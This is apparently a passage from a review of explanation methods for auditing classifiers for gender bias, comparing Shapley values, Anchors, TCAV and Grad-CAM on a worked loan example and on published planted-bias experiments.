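Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, so they measure one input's effect by setting it and leaving the others alone. On this view, the conditional score of −0.067 for sex is a mistake, because the model never reads that column.

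An experiment by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, supports the conditional version. They trained a neural network to predict income from census records, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its conditional value was similar to the first network's. An auditor relying on the interventional value would have cleared the second network, even though its predictions had barely changed.

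In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and simulated applicants who improved their applications by setting features to the average, starting with the one the explanation ranked highest. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with interventional rankings. For the refused woman, the choice would not matter, because both versions give the career break the most negative score, and removing it would get her the loan. For finding proxies, Chen and colleagues suggest the conditional version, but note that an auditor could also just check which columns correlate with the protected attribute.

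*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes drawbacks of both versions. Conditional scores depend on which columns the auditor includes in the explanation. If she leaves out the sex column here, the career-break score changes from −0.367 to −0.45, although the model is the same. Interventional scores depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic combinations of features, where its behaviour may be erratic. The invented data avoid that problem because every combination of sex, qualification and career break occurs.

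Common software would give sex a score of zero. SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, assumes that features are independent, and Kumar and colleagues point out that SHAP's conditional algorithm for decision trees cannot give a nonzero score to a column that the trees don't use. To get the −0.067, an auditor has to model the correlations separately.

If the auditor is willing to assume that sex influences career breaks, she can use the method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which divides a feature's total effect into direct and indirect parts. For this woman, sex would have a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −0.067. The two numbers together are more useful than either alone because they distinguish reading the sex column from acting on a consequence of sex. She could also use asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders in which a cause comes before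 its effects. Sex comes before the career break in three of the six orders, and averaging over those doubles the score for sex to −0.133.

Even the way a column is coded can change its importance score. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a census income model fixed and grouped ages into ranges before explaining its predictions. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. When they merged white and Black people, or white and Asian people, into one category, the importance of race could fall almost to zero. A lender could present any of these changes as routine data preparation.

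### A rule that can name an unused attribute

The precision of an anchor for this refusal depends on whether the sampler draws whole rows of real applicants who satisfy the rule or inserts the rule's values into random rows.

| Rule | Precision, whole rows | Precision, pasted values | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Woman | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Career break | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
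| Qualified | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With whole rows and a threshold of 0.95, the anchor is "career break". If the auditor lowers the threshold to 0.75, "woman" also passes, and the method selects it because it covers more applicants. The explanation then names an attribute that is not an input to the model. The bank refuses 80% of women who apply, so the explanation is true of its applicants, but a reader could easily mistake it for the model's reason.

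For a man with the same qualification and career break, the anchor would be "career break", because the bank refuses only 60% of men and the rule "man" therefore falls below the 0.75 precision threshold. The model treats the two applicants identically, yet their explanations suggest that it refused her for being a woman and him for taking time off. Compared with the empty rule, the condition "woman" raises precision only from 0.7 to 0.8.

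In practice, "woman" would probably not appear at either threshold, because the tabular sampler of Ribeiro and colleagues pastes values, as does the open-source version of Anchors in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*. The anchor would then be "career break" at both thresholds. This correctly identifies the reason for the model's decision but doesn't show that the reason affects women three times as often as men.

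### Sufficient, necessary or contributing

The same sampling choice affects SHAP and Anchors because the two methods use the same quantity. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, prove that both $v(S)$ and the precision of an anchor measure sufficiency, the probability of an outcome given some of the features. For a refusal, if both methods sample in the same way,

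$$\mathrm{prec}(S) = 1 - v(S).$$

Sex alone has a conditional $v$ of 0.2 and a precision of 0.8 with whole rows. The interventional figures are 0.3 and 0.7. Anchors searches for one set of features with high enough sufficiency, while a Shapley value averages how much a feature changes the sufficiency of many sets. "Woman" can therefore be an anchor with a precision of 0.8 even though sex has a Shapley value of only −0.067, since most of that precision is present without knowing her sex.

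Watson and colleagues measure necessity separately, as the share of people with an outcome who satisfy the condition. Of the 140 refusals in the first table, 80 went to people with a career break and 80 to women, so both conditions score 57%. This measure describes who gets refused and cannot distinguish the career break from a characteristic that merely accompanies it.

Another test of necessity is to change one feature and see whether the decision changes. The woman would get the loan if her career break were removed, but not if only her recorded sex were changed. This test identifies the career break as the reason for her refusal, though it would fail for an unqualified applicant with a break, whom the model would refuse either way.

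Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) applied a similar test to income and credit models in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. They searched for counterfactuals, altered copies of an application that get the opposite prediction. On two of the datasets, they found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three ranked by LIME or SHAP than by changing any one of the top three. Features with high contributions were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On a hospital admissions model with over 200 features, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and a counterfactual method favoured information from triage. An auditor who saw only the SHAP ranking would have had the most reason to suspect unfairness.

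### The most similar applicant

Suppose the bank instead explains the refusal by showing a randomly chosen earlier applicant with the same $q$ and $z$. Among 100 women and 100 men, 30 women and 10 men match, so the example is a woman with probability 0.75. A refused man with the same record would be shown a woman just as often. Sex played no part in choosing the example, but a viewer cannot tell this from the example.

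Adding a contrasting case can make the impression worse. The closest approved applicants are qualified people without a career break, 20 women and 40 men. If the bank picks one refused and one approved applicant independently, the pair is a refused woman and an approved man half the time, and a refused man and an approved woman one time in twelve. Viewers would often see what looks like a direct comparison of the sexes, even though the career break caused the different decisions.

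A more informative display would match a woman and a man on both columns and show that they got the same decision. This would be good evidence that the model does not use sex, at least for that combination of values. It would also hide the gap completely, because matching on career breaks removes the group difference that causes the gap.

### Sensitivity along the direction for "woman"

To apply TCAV, suppose that $q$ and $z$ are the activations of a network's last hidden layer. The average activations are (0.5, 0.6) for women and (0.5, 0.2) for men. The difference is (0, 0.4), so the "woman" CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0, 1). The score's gradient is (2, −3), which gives every applicant a directional derivative of −3. The TCAV score for approval is therefore 0.

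As with the engineer rule, TCAV has flagged the proxy. The result would also pass a significance test, because random directions would score 0 or 1 about equally often and average close to 0.5. But no nonlinearity follows this layer, so the extreme score is the artefact that Nicolson and colleagues warn about, and it carries no information beyond the sign.

If the weight changes from −3 to −0.01, a qualified applicant with a career break scores 0.99 instead of −2, and the bank approves everyone who is qualified. Approval rates become equal at 50%. The derivative is −0.01, which is still negative for everyone, so the TCAV score stays at 0. But the Shapley value of the career break for the approval decision falls to 0 in both versions, and the woman's anchor becomes "qualified", with a precision of 1.

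Kim and colleagues allow for a size-based measure, and a simple version of it works well in this example. Multiplying the derivative by the 0.4 difference in average activations gives −1.2 for the original model, exactly the difference between women's and men's average scores, and −0.004 for the altered model. However, a gap in scores doesn't always mean a gap in approvals. If the bank approved every score above −5, all applicants would get loans, but the original model's score gap would still be 1.2.

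### Recovering the fairness gap

None of these explanations of the woman's refusal contains the 20-point gap. A man with the same record has the same interventional scores, so her explanation cannot reveal a difference between groups. A large score for the career break does not imply a difference either. If 60% of men had also taken breaks, the bank would approve 20% of each group, and the career break would still score −0.30 for her.

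An auditor can recover the gap in approval rates between women and men from Shapley values by computing them for every applicant and averaging each feature's values separately for the two groups. Each applicant's values add up to that person's outcome minus the overall average, so the differences between the group averages add up to the gap.

| Share of the gap, women minus men | Interventional | Conditional |
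|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | −0.10 |
| Career break | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Qualification | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The attributions add up to the gap in approval rates, which the auditor could get by subtracting one rate from the other. The way the gap is divided among features is new information, and it depends on whether the attributions are interventional or conditional. The interventional version is easier to act on here because it assigns the whole gap to the column that the bank would have to change, while the conditional version assigns half of it to a column that the model does not use.

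*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The method first measures the gap in a chosen outcome, then divides it among the features and tests whether each feature contributes differently for the two groups. The paper compares five ways of dividing the gap on census income data. In most of them, age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, and marital status disadvantaged men. These opposing contributions would partly cancel in the total, so the total gap can be small even when individual features contribute a lot.

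### Whether a career break is a legitimate ground

Suppose two banks use this model and receive identical applications. At the first, every qualified applicant would repay, with or without a career break. At the second, only qualified applicants without a break would repay. The approval rates are the same at both banks, and so are all the explanations above, because none of them uses repayment records.

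The banks differ greatly on equal opportunity. The first approves 40% of the women who would repay and 80% of the men who would, a gap of 40 points. The second approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. An auditor needs the repayment records to tell the banks apart, and better explanations of the model would not replace those records.

Whether the second bank is fair can't be determined from the records. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues mention conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates among people who share the characteristics considered legitimate. At both banks, the model fails this criterion by 40 points if qualification is the only legitimate characteristic, but the gap is zero if the career break also counts. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues regard the choice between fairness criteria as a matter of ethical values.

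The second bank could argue that it should not have to make loans that will not be repaid. A critic could reply that returning mothers may default more often because employers pay them less, and that the bank adds to a disadvantage they did not choose. Data on wages and repayment could show whether lower pay is the cause. Lawmakers, courts and the bank itself have to decide whether the bank may still refuse three times as many qualified women as qualified men.

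## Experiments with a planted bias that the auditor suspects

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan model against its formula. A trained image network has no readable formula, so researchers test explanations by planting a bias in it. They arrange the training data so that the network learns to depend on some signal, then look for that signal in the explanations. TCAV's task is easiest when the auditor already knows what to look for, because she can supply the right concept. The two experiments that compare TCAV with heatmaps most directly date from 2018 and 2020, and their networks are old by current standards.

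### The captions test

Kim and colleagues ran the earlier experiment in the paper that introduced TCAV. They wrote captions at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always named the right class, so a network could learn to rely on the word "cab" and ignore the vehicle. In the others, each picture had a fixed chance, such as 30%, of carrying a random word like "rabbit", and this chance was the noise level. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

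To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture. They then built one CAV from the pictures of a class and another from its captions, for which they shuffled all the other pixels.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose with the noise level. This is good evidence for TCAV, although accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of how much a network relies on the picture. A network could follow the caption whenever there is one and still recognise a cab when there isn't.

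Kim and colleagues then tested heatmaps on 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They made heatmaps for the networks with 0% and 100% noise, using Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two methods that average pixel gradients over many altered copies of the picture. Each person saw six sets of four pictures with their heatmaps, all from the same network, and rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

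Participants identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings did not differ significantly between the concepts or were higher for the wrong one. Whenever one heatmap method led people to the right answer, the other did not. People were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

The comparison was unequal because the researchers checked TCAV scores directly against the truth, but judged the heatmaps by the answers of people who had seen four examples. The result shows that these people could not find the answer in these maps. The maps may still have contained it, because nobody calculated, for example, how much of each map's brightness fell on the caption. The researchers also did not test Grad-CAM, the method that had helped to expose the gender bias in the doctor and nurse photographs.

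### Heatmaps scored without readers

Yang and Kim (2019) ran a fairer comparison in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Since they knew which pixels belonged to the object, they could average a heatmap's brightness inside the object's outline without needing a person to interpret the heatmap.

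They trained ten scene classifiers. In the first classifier's training images, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did, so the dog perfectly predicted a bamboo forest. For each later classifier, they added the dog to one more type of scene, until it appeared in all ten and no longer helped to tell them apart. They measured how much a classifier relied on the dog by how much accuracy it lost on bamboo forests when the dog was removed.

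TCAV scores tracked this loss best, with Grad-CAM a close second. The other heatmaps, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, changed far less between classifiers. The captions test had used two of these weaker methods but not Grad-CAM.

The ten classifiers fall into two groups more than they form a graded scale. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when it appeared in one to six types of scene, but by at most 2 points when it appeared in seven or more. A method could therefore do well just by telling the first six classifiers from the last four. A dog also has an outline, which makes a heatmap easy to score, whereas gender in a photograph has no outline.

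### Doctors and nurses in five gender mixes

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, planted a gender bias. They downloaded photographs of doctors and nurses from an image search, with equal numbers for each combination of occupation, gender and skin colour. They then fine-tuned AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on five mixes of these photographs. Men made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the doctors, and women made up the same share of the nurses in each mix.

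| Men among training doctors | Accuracy, male doctors (%) | Accuracy, female doctors (%) | Accuracy, male nurses (%) | Accuracy, female nurses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.0 | 62.8 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| 75% | 77.8 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| 50% | 79.4 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 72.1 |
| 25% | 71.4 | 77.5 | 84.4 | 72.1 |
| 0% | 66.7 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 53.5 |

An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. The last network was right 86.0% of the time on test photographs with the same skew as its training data, but 73.0% of the time when all four groups were weighted equally.

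Tong and Kagal measured unfairness as the accuracy gap between men and women, averaged over the two occupations. For the first network the gap is 18.2 points among doctors and 20.5 among nurses, which averages to 19.4.

To use Grad-CAM, they listed the features they considered gendered, which were the face, head, hair and headwear specific to one gender, such as a hijab but not a surgical cap. They examined 50 heatmaps for each of the four groups in each network, 1,000 in all, and noted which ones highlighted a listed feature. Their best measure compares error rates between men and women using only the pictures whose heatmaps did so. In the first network, these pictures include 10 male doctors and 8 female doctors, and the network misclassified 3 of the men and 7 of the women, a difference of 57.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives 61.6 for nurses, and the average is 59.6.

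For TCAV, they collected 100 photographs for each gender and took the difference between the "man" and "woman" scores in each class. In the first network, the scores were 100% and 54% for the doctor class and 98% and 56% for the nurse class, an average difference of 44.0 percentage points.

| Men among training doctors | Accuracy gap (points) | TCAV measure | Best Grad-CAM measure |
|---|---|---|---|
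| 100% | 19.4 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 37.5 | 15.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 34.5 | 39.3 |

The TCAV measure clearly separates the balanced network from the four skewed ones, but it is almost useless as a guide to severity among the skewed networks. The network with a gap of 3.7 points has a higher reading than the one with a gap of 25.9 points.

A network may still use gender, as TCAV indicates, even if the uniform outweighs the face for most people and the accuracy gap stays small. Tong and Kagal had no separate measure of that use, so their data can't show whether TCAV is correct. But an auditor deciding whether a model is acceptable would be misled if she took 37.5 as a sign of severe unfairness.

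### How much better Grad-CAM did

The best Grad-CAM measure ranks the five networks in nearly the same order as their accuracy gaps. Tong and Kagal report no correlations, but the rank correlation with the accuracy gap, calculated from their table, is 0.9 for Grad-CAM and 0.5 for TCAV. The reported gap of 2.0 for the balanced network looks like an error, since the calculation that reproduces the other four gaps gives 4.0. Using 4.0 lowers the correlations to 0.8 and 0.2.

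Five networks, one for each mix, are too few to establish much. Each Grad-CAM error rate also rests on only 6 to 13 pictures, so a different verdict on one picture could move a rate by 8 points or more. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that a concept score is automatically the better tool for a concept like gender.

The Grad-CAM measure also requires the gender of everyone photographed. An auditor who has those labels and the correct occupations can compute the accuracy gap directly, without heatmaps. A simpler measure, the share of all heatmaps that highlight a gendered feature on a misclassified picture, requires no gender labels. Its values were 9.5%, 6.5%, 3.5%, 4.0% and 7.0%, and their rank correlation with the reported gaps is 0.8, but someone still has to read every heatmap.

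A highlighted face in a single heatmap was very weak evidence of which network produced it, because the share of heatmaps that highlighted a gendered feature was 16% for the balanced network and between 18% and 20% for the others. Tong and Kagal also show a male nurse whom two networks classified differently, although both heatmaps focused on his face. Both networks had been trained mostly or wholly on male doctors.

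### Direction of the bias in the TCAV scores

The TCAV measure drops the sign of each difference, which is informative. For the doctor class, the score for "man" minus the score for "woman" was 46, 39, 7, −33 and −32 across the five networks. The direction is right every time, and the size levels off once the training data are moderately skewed.

The nurse scores are harder to accept. All the training nurses in the first network were women, yet "man" scored 98% for the nurse class and "woman" 56%. An auditor would conclude that this network favours male nurses, but it recognised 57.0% of male nurses and 77.5% of female nurses. Perhaps these columns record how the doctor output responds to pictures of nurses. If they describe the nurse output, they indicate the wrong direction of bias in all four skewed networks.

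The scores also don't fit the stated method. Tong and Kagal say they used the opposite gender as the negative examples for each gender concept. The scores for "man" and "woman" should then add up to about 100%, as with any relative CAV, but for the doctor class they add up to between 149% and 171%. The calculation may have involved some other contrast, and both scores may partly reflect something that the photographs of men and women share, such as a person in the frame.

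### The concept photographs and the cost of using them

Tong and Kagal noticed that most of the people in their gender photographs were white. In a parallel experiment on basketball and volleyball players, the gender concepts defined by these photographs scored higher for volleyball but not for basketball, and Tong and Kagal concluded that the concepts measured race and gender together. An auditor could have reported a gender bias in volleyball that was partly about race.

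Popoola and Sheppard raise a related worry that, in medical images, a concept built from patients in the majority may produce a less meaningful vector for patients whose bodies differ from the examples. A reassuring TCAV score would then be least reliable for these patients, who are the main concern of a fairness audit.

The concept photographs also transferred badly between tasks. Tong and Kagal first tried pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection that Kim and colleagues had suggested for fairness work. It performed poorly, apparently because it contains head portraits, while the pictures of doctors and nurses showed their whole bodies. This weakens one of TCAV's practical advantages, that an auditor can collect pictures for a gender concept once and reuse them.

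A single Grad-CAM heatmap can show any of several biases, which should be an advantage when more than one is present, but in Tong and Kagal's experiment the stronger bias hid the weaker one. They trained a network on players with both a gender skew and a jersey-colour skew. Most heatmaps correctly highlighted the jersey and shorts, since jersey colour caused the larger disparity, but this made the effect of gender difficult to estimate.

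Neither method saved much work. Reading a heatmap took about as much effort as labelling the photograph for one attribute, and collecting concept photographs took about as much as collecting a test set for a direct audit. Tong and Kagal conclude that explanations are not significantly more efficient than a direct audit and are worse at estimating the degree of bias. In a master's thesis on the same question, *Detecting bias in image classification using model explanations* (2020), Tong is slightly more favourable, concluding that explanations help to detect bias in most scenarios but are noisy and poor at measuring its degree.

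### High scores for small effects

TCAV's trouble with size is not peculiar to doctors and nurses. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, compared its scores with the effect of actually changing a concept in the picture. For a classifier $f$ and a concept $C$, the effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\bigr],$$

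where $I$ is the image and $do$ means that the researcher sets the concept and leaves everything else alone.

Their cleanest test used drawings of a single bar. The classifier had to say whether the bar was horizontal or vertical, and its colour was the planted signal. The researchers could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew colour's effect on the classifier exactly. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the classifier ignored colour and the effect was 0.00, but the TCAV score was 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the effect was 0.58 and the TCAV score was 1.00.

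They also planted a link between hair colour and sex in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and trained classifiers to tell women from men. To estimate the effect of hair colour, they changed it with StarGAN, an image generator.

| Blonde women in training (%) | Blonde men in training (%) | Estimated effect of hair colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.049 | 0.755 |
| 99 | 50 | 0.176 | 0.953 |
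| 98 | 2 | 0.448 | 1.000 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.468 | 0.978 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.523 | 1.000 |

The scores rise with the effect, but mostly while the effect is weak. Once the effect reaches 0.18, the score rises by only another 0.05, even if the effect triples. TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, which would produce this pattern.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the problem to correlation between the concept and the class, which TCAV does not distinguish from influence. This is probably part of the cause. The estimates for CelebA are also less reliable than those for the bars, because a generator that turns hair blonde may also alter makeup or skin tone. The one exception in their results was coloured digits, where TCAV's average score fell from 0.160 to 0.117 as the true average effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, so it overstated the effect but followed it fairly well.

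An auditor who gets a high score for "woman" should therefore also change the pictures, as Goyal and colleagues did, and record how much the output changes.

### Recent experiments with sex as the planted signal

Recent work seldom applies a concept method and a heatmap to the same demographic test. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses both to measure planted signals, taking the share of the heatmap that falls on the signal and the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. But its signals are artefacts, such as a timestamp on an image or noise in a heart recording. *E-TCAV* (2026) tests a gender classifier with concepts such as "moustache" and "lipstick", and relies on correlations already in CelebA.

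Researchers have tested heatmaps more thoroughly. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, planted a link between sex and the label in three tasks: blond hair in CelebA, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the most skewed sets of faces and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 training images went against the pattern.

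Their method, OSCAR, replaces the human reader with a calculation on three networks. One is the network under audit. Another predicts sex from the same kind of image, and a reference network learns the original task from data balanced by sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their Grad-CAM scores, which gives the rankings $u$ for the audited network, $v$ for the sex classifier and $w$ for the reference. It then removes whatever $w$ can predict from the other two and correlates the remainders:

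$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\bigl(u - \hat{u}(w),\; v - \hat{v}(w)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{u}(w)$ and $\hat{v}(w)$ are straight-line predictions. A high value means that the audited network looks where the sex classifier looks, beyond what the task itself would require.

With the strongest planted bias and a fine grid of regions, the correlation on faces was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another. As the share of training images that broke the pattern rose to 40%, the correlation fell below zero on faces and towards zero on X-rays. TCAV did not show this graded response in the doctor and nurse experiment.

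Achara and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise sex from each network's last internal layer, and scored it by the chance that it ranks a random man and a random woman correctly. With ResNet-50, this was 0.982 under the strongest bias and 0.972 with balanced training on faces, and 0.924 and 0.909 on X-rays. With the other network, it fell from 0.877 to 0.758 on X-rays. Evidently, a network can encode sex very clearly but make little use of it.

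The experiment confirms that an accurate "woman" CAV is no evidence of bias. The result doesn't count against TCAV, because the experiment stopped at the linear classifier and included no TCAV scores.

The regions OSCAR picks out seem to matter to the predictions, at least on faces. Achara and colleagues weakened the regions linked to sex and strengthened those linked to the task, without changing the network's weights. For ResNet-50, accuracy in the combination of sex and hair colour with the lowest accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With randomly displaced maps, it averaged 21.1%. On X-rays, ResNet-50 gained only about four percentage points, and the other network did slightly worse than before.

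### Two heatmap measures that disagree about blond hair

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare heatmaps more simply. They scale two maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ so that each adds up to 1, and compute

$$B(M_1,M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i} M_{1,i}\,M_{2,i}}{\sum_{i} \bigl(\tfrac{M_{1,i}+M_{2,i}}{2}\bigr)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the positions in the map. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Two maps that each cover two cells equally and share one of them score 0.67.

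On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds, this measure tracked the planted bias well. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, the overlap between the heatmap and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 0.81 to 0.21.

Serianni and colleagues varied the correlation between sex and hair in CelebA and compared each hair heatmap with the heatmap for "male". The overlap followed the planted correlation closely for wavy hair (Kendall rank correlation of 0.785) but had almost no relationship to it for blond hair (0.007). The researchers suspect that a hidden factor links blond hair to sex regardless of the proportions in the training data.

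This seems to contradict OSCAR, which tracked a planted bias in blond hair. But the correlation between sex and hair colour ran from about 0.99 down to 0.2 in OSCAR's experiment, and only from 0.5 to 0.1 in magnitude in the other. OSCAR also subtracts the attribution expected from a balanced network. Any network that classifies hair will use regions near the face, so without that subtraction the overlap with a sex classifier may stay high for reasons other than bias. Achara and colleagues likewise found that the plain correlation between the two rankings responded less to the planted bias than the adjusted one did.

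Both measures can use only location. Serianni and colleagues found an overlap of 0.86 between eyeglasses and "male" because both depend on the area around the eyes, even though the two labels are only weakly related. They had to train further networks, on faces with glasses and faces without, to show that the features were different. TCAV could in principle use a gender concept to separate two traits that share a location, which is the best remaining argument for it in such cases.

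Finding the concept automatically is less promising, so an auditor who suspects gender bias does better to supply examples of gender. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, split a network's activations into concepts without using group labels and ranked them by how they changed when the network's errors were corrected. On Waterbirds, the suspect concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background. On CelebA, the average correlation with gender was 0.16, and no concept exceeded 0.4. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts still improved accuracy in the worst group by up to 10.4 points, so they affected the predictions even though those from CelebA were, on average, only weakly correlated with gender.

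Averages over a dataset can also hide a bias that affects only some pictures. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore apply the OSCAR calculation to each image and sort the resulting maps into recurring patterns. Across five datasets, some patterns had much higher error rates than others, so an auditor can use them to decide which pictures to inspect first. The method still needs sex labels and a reference network trained on balanced data. The heatmaps add to each group's accuracy figures by showing which part of the image is involved in the problem.

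## Experiments where the auditor does not know the bias

In the doctor and nurse experiment, the researchers already suspected gender bias, so they could collect photographs of women for TCAV and decide in advance to look for faces and hair in heatmaps. An auditor who does not suspect a particular bias has to find it before she can test for it. TCAV scores only the concepts she supplies. If a hiring network favours portraits with a studio backdrop, the scores for "smile" and "glasses" may not reveal it.

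Heatmaps don't require a list of concepts, which ought to help. However, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that a heatmap also depends on what the auditor chooses to inspect. If a network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, the heatmap can highlight the tag only when the X-ray has one. The auditor also has to generate the heatmap for the class that the tag predicts, and then realise that a highlighted tag is a problem.

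### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues, who include the lead author of the TCAV paper, planted signals in three image collections. The collections were 12,282 training X-rays of hands in five age categories, 5,778 training X-rays of knees in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The signal was a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

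They then confirmed that the models had learned the signal. Let $j$ be the class that goes with the signal, $\hat{y}(x)$ the model's prediction for a clean image $x$, and $x^{+}$ the same image with the signal added. The model's reliance on the signal is

$$\Pr\bigl(\hat{y}(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

If a model puts 100 hand images in other age categories, and pasting the tag on them moves 90 into the pre-puberty class, its reliance is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model reliant if its reliance was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This directly tests whether the model uses the signal, but an auditor can run the test only if she knows which signal to add.

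### Heatmaps of reliant and normal models

Adebayo and colleagues used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare heatmaps. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

The known-signal measure takes an image that contains the signal and compares the heatmap of a model that relies on the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value means the two maps are similar, which is good. The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the signal and compares the same model's heatmap with a normal model's. A high value is bad here, because someone who sees only images without the signal would not notice anything wrong. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images that contain the signal. A high value is also bad, because it means the heatmaps look alike whether or not the model uses the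 signal.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that keeps only positive values as it works backwards through the network.

| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
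| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, and all four failed on the blur. The blur result is less certain than it looks in the table, because another table in the paper's appendix appears to give values between 0.49 and 0.92 for the same comparison. Gender in a photograph is probably somewhere between the tag and the blur as a signal, since it is visible but has no outline.

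The false alarms are more worrying for an auditor. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map's similarity to this ideal was 0.76 for a normal model and 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag, so the map highlighted the tag at least as strongly when the model ignored it. The similarity measure may exaggerate this, because two mostly dark maps resemble each other wherever both are dark. Even so, a highlighted face would be poor evidence that a model uses the face.

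The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the reliant and normal models produced different maps of clean images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. That is reasonable for an auditor who has only one model, because she has no normal model to compare it with. But it is hard to say whether the difference came from the tag or from ordinary variation between training runs without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ.

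### TCAV with and without the right concept

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues built CAVs for these regions and for the planted signals, training 100 linear classifiers for each concept. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores could plausibly come from the same distribution.

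When the planted signal was among the concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. When only the clinical concepts were available, it found no significant difference between models that relied on the signal and normal models, for any of the three signals. A model could rely almost entirely on a hospital tag while its scores for wrists and finger joints looked normal. Supplying the right concept is therefore necessary but not always enough. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, since it did not indicate that normal models relied on the planted signals.

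The paper reports these comparisons as significance tests, so the size of the differences is unclear. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

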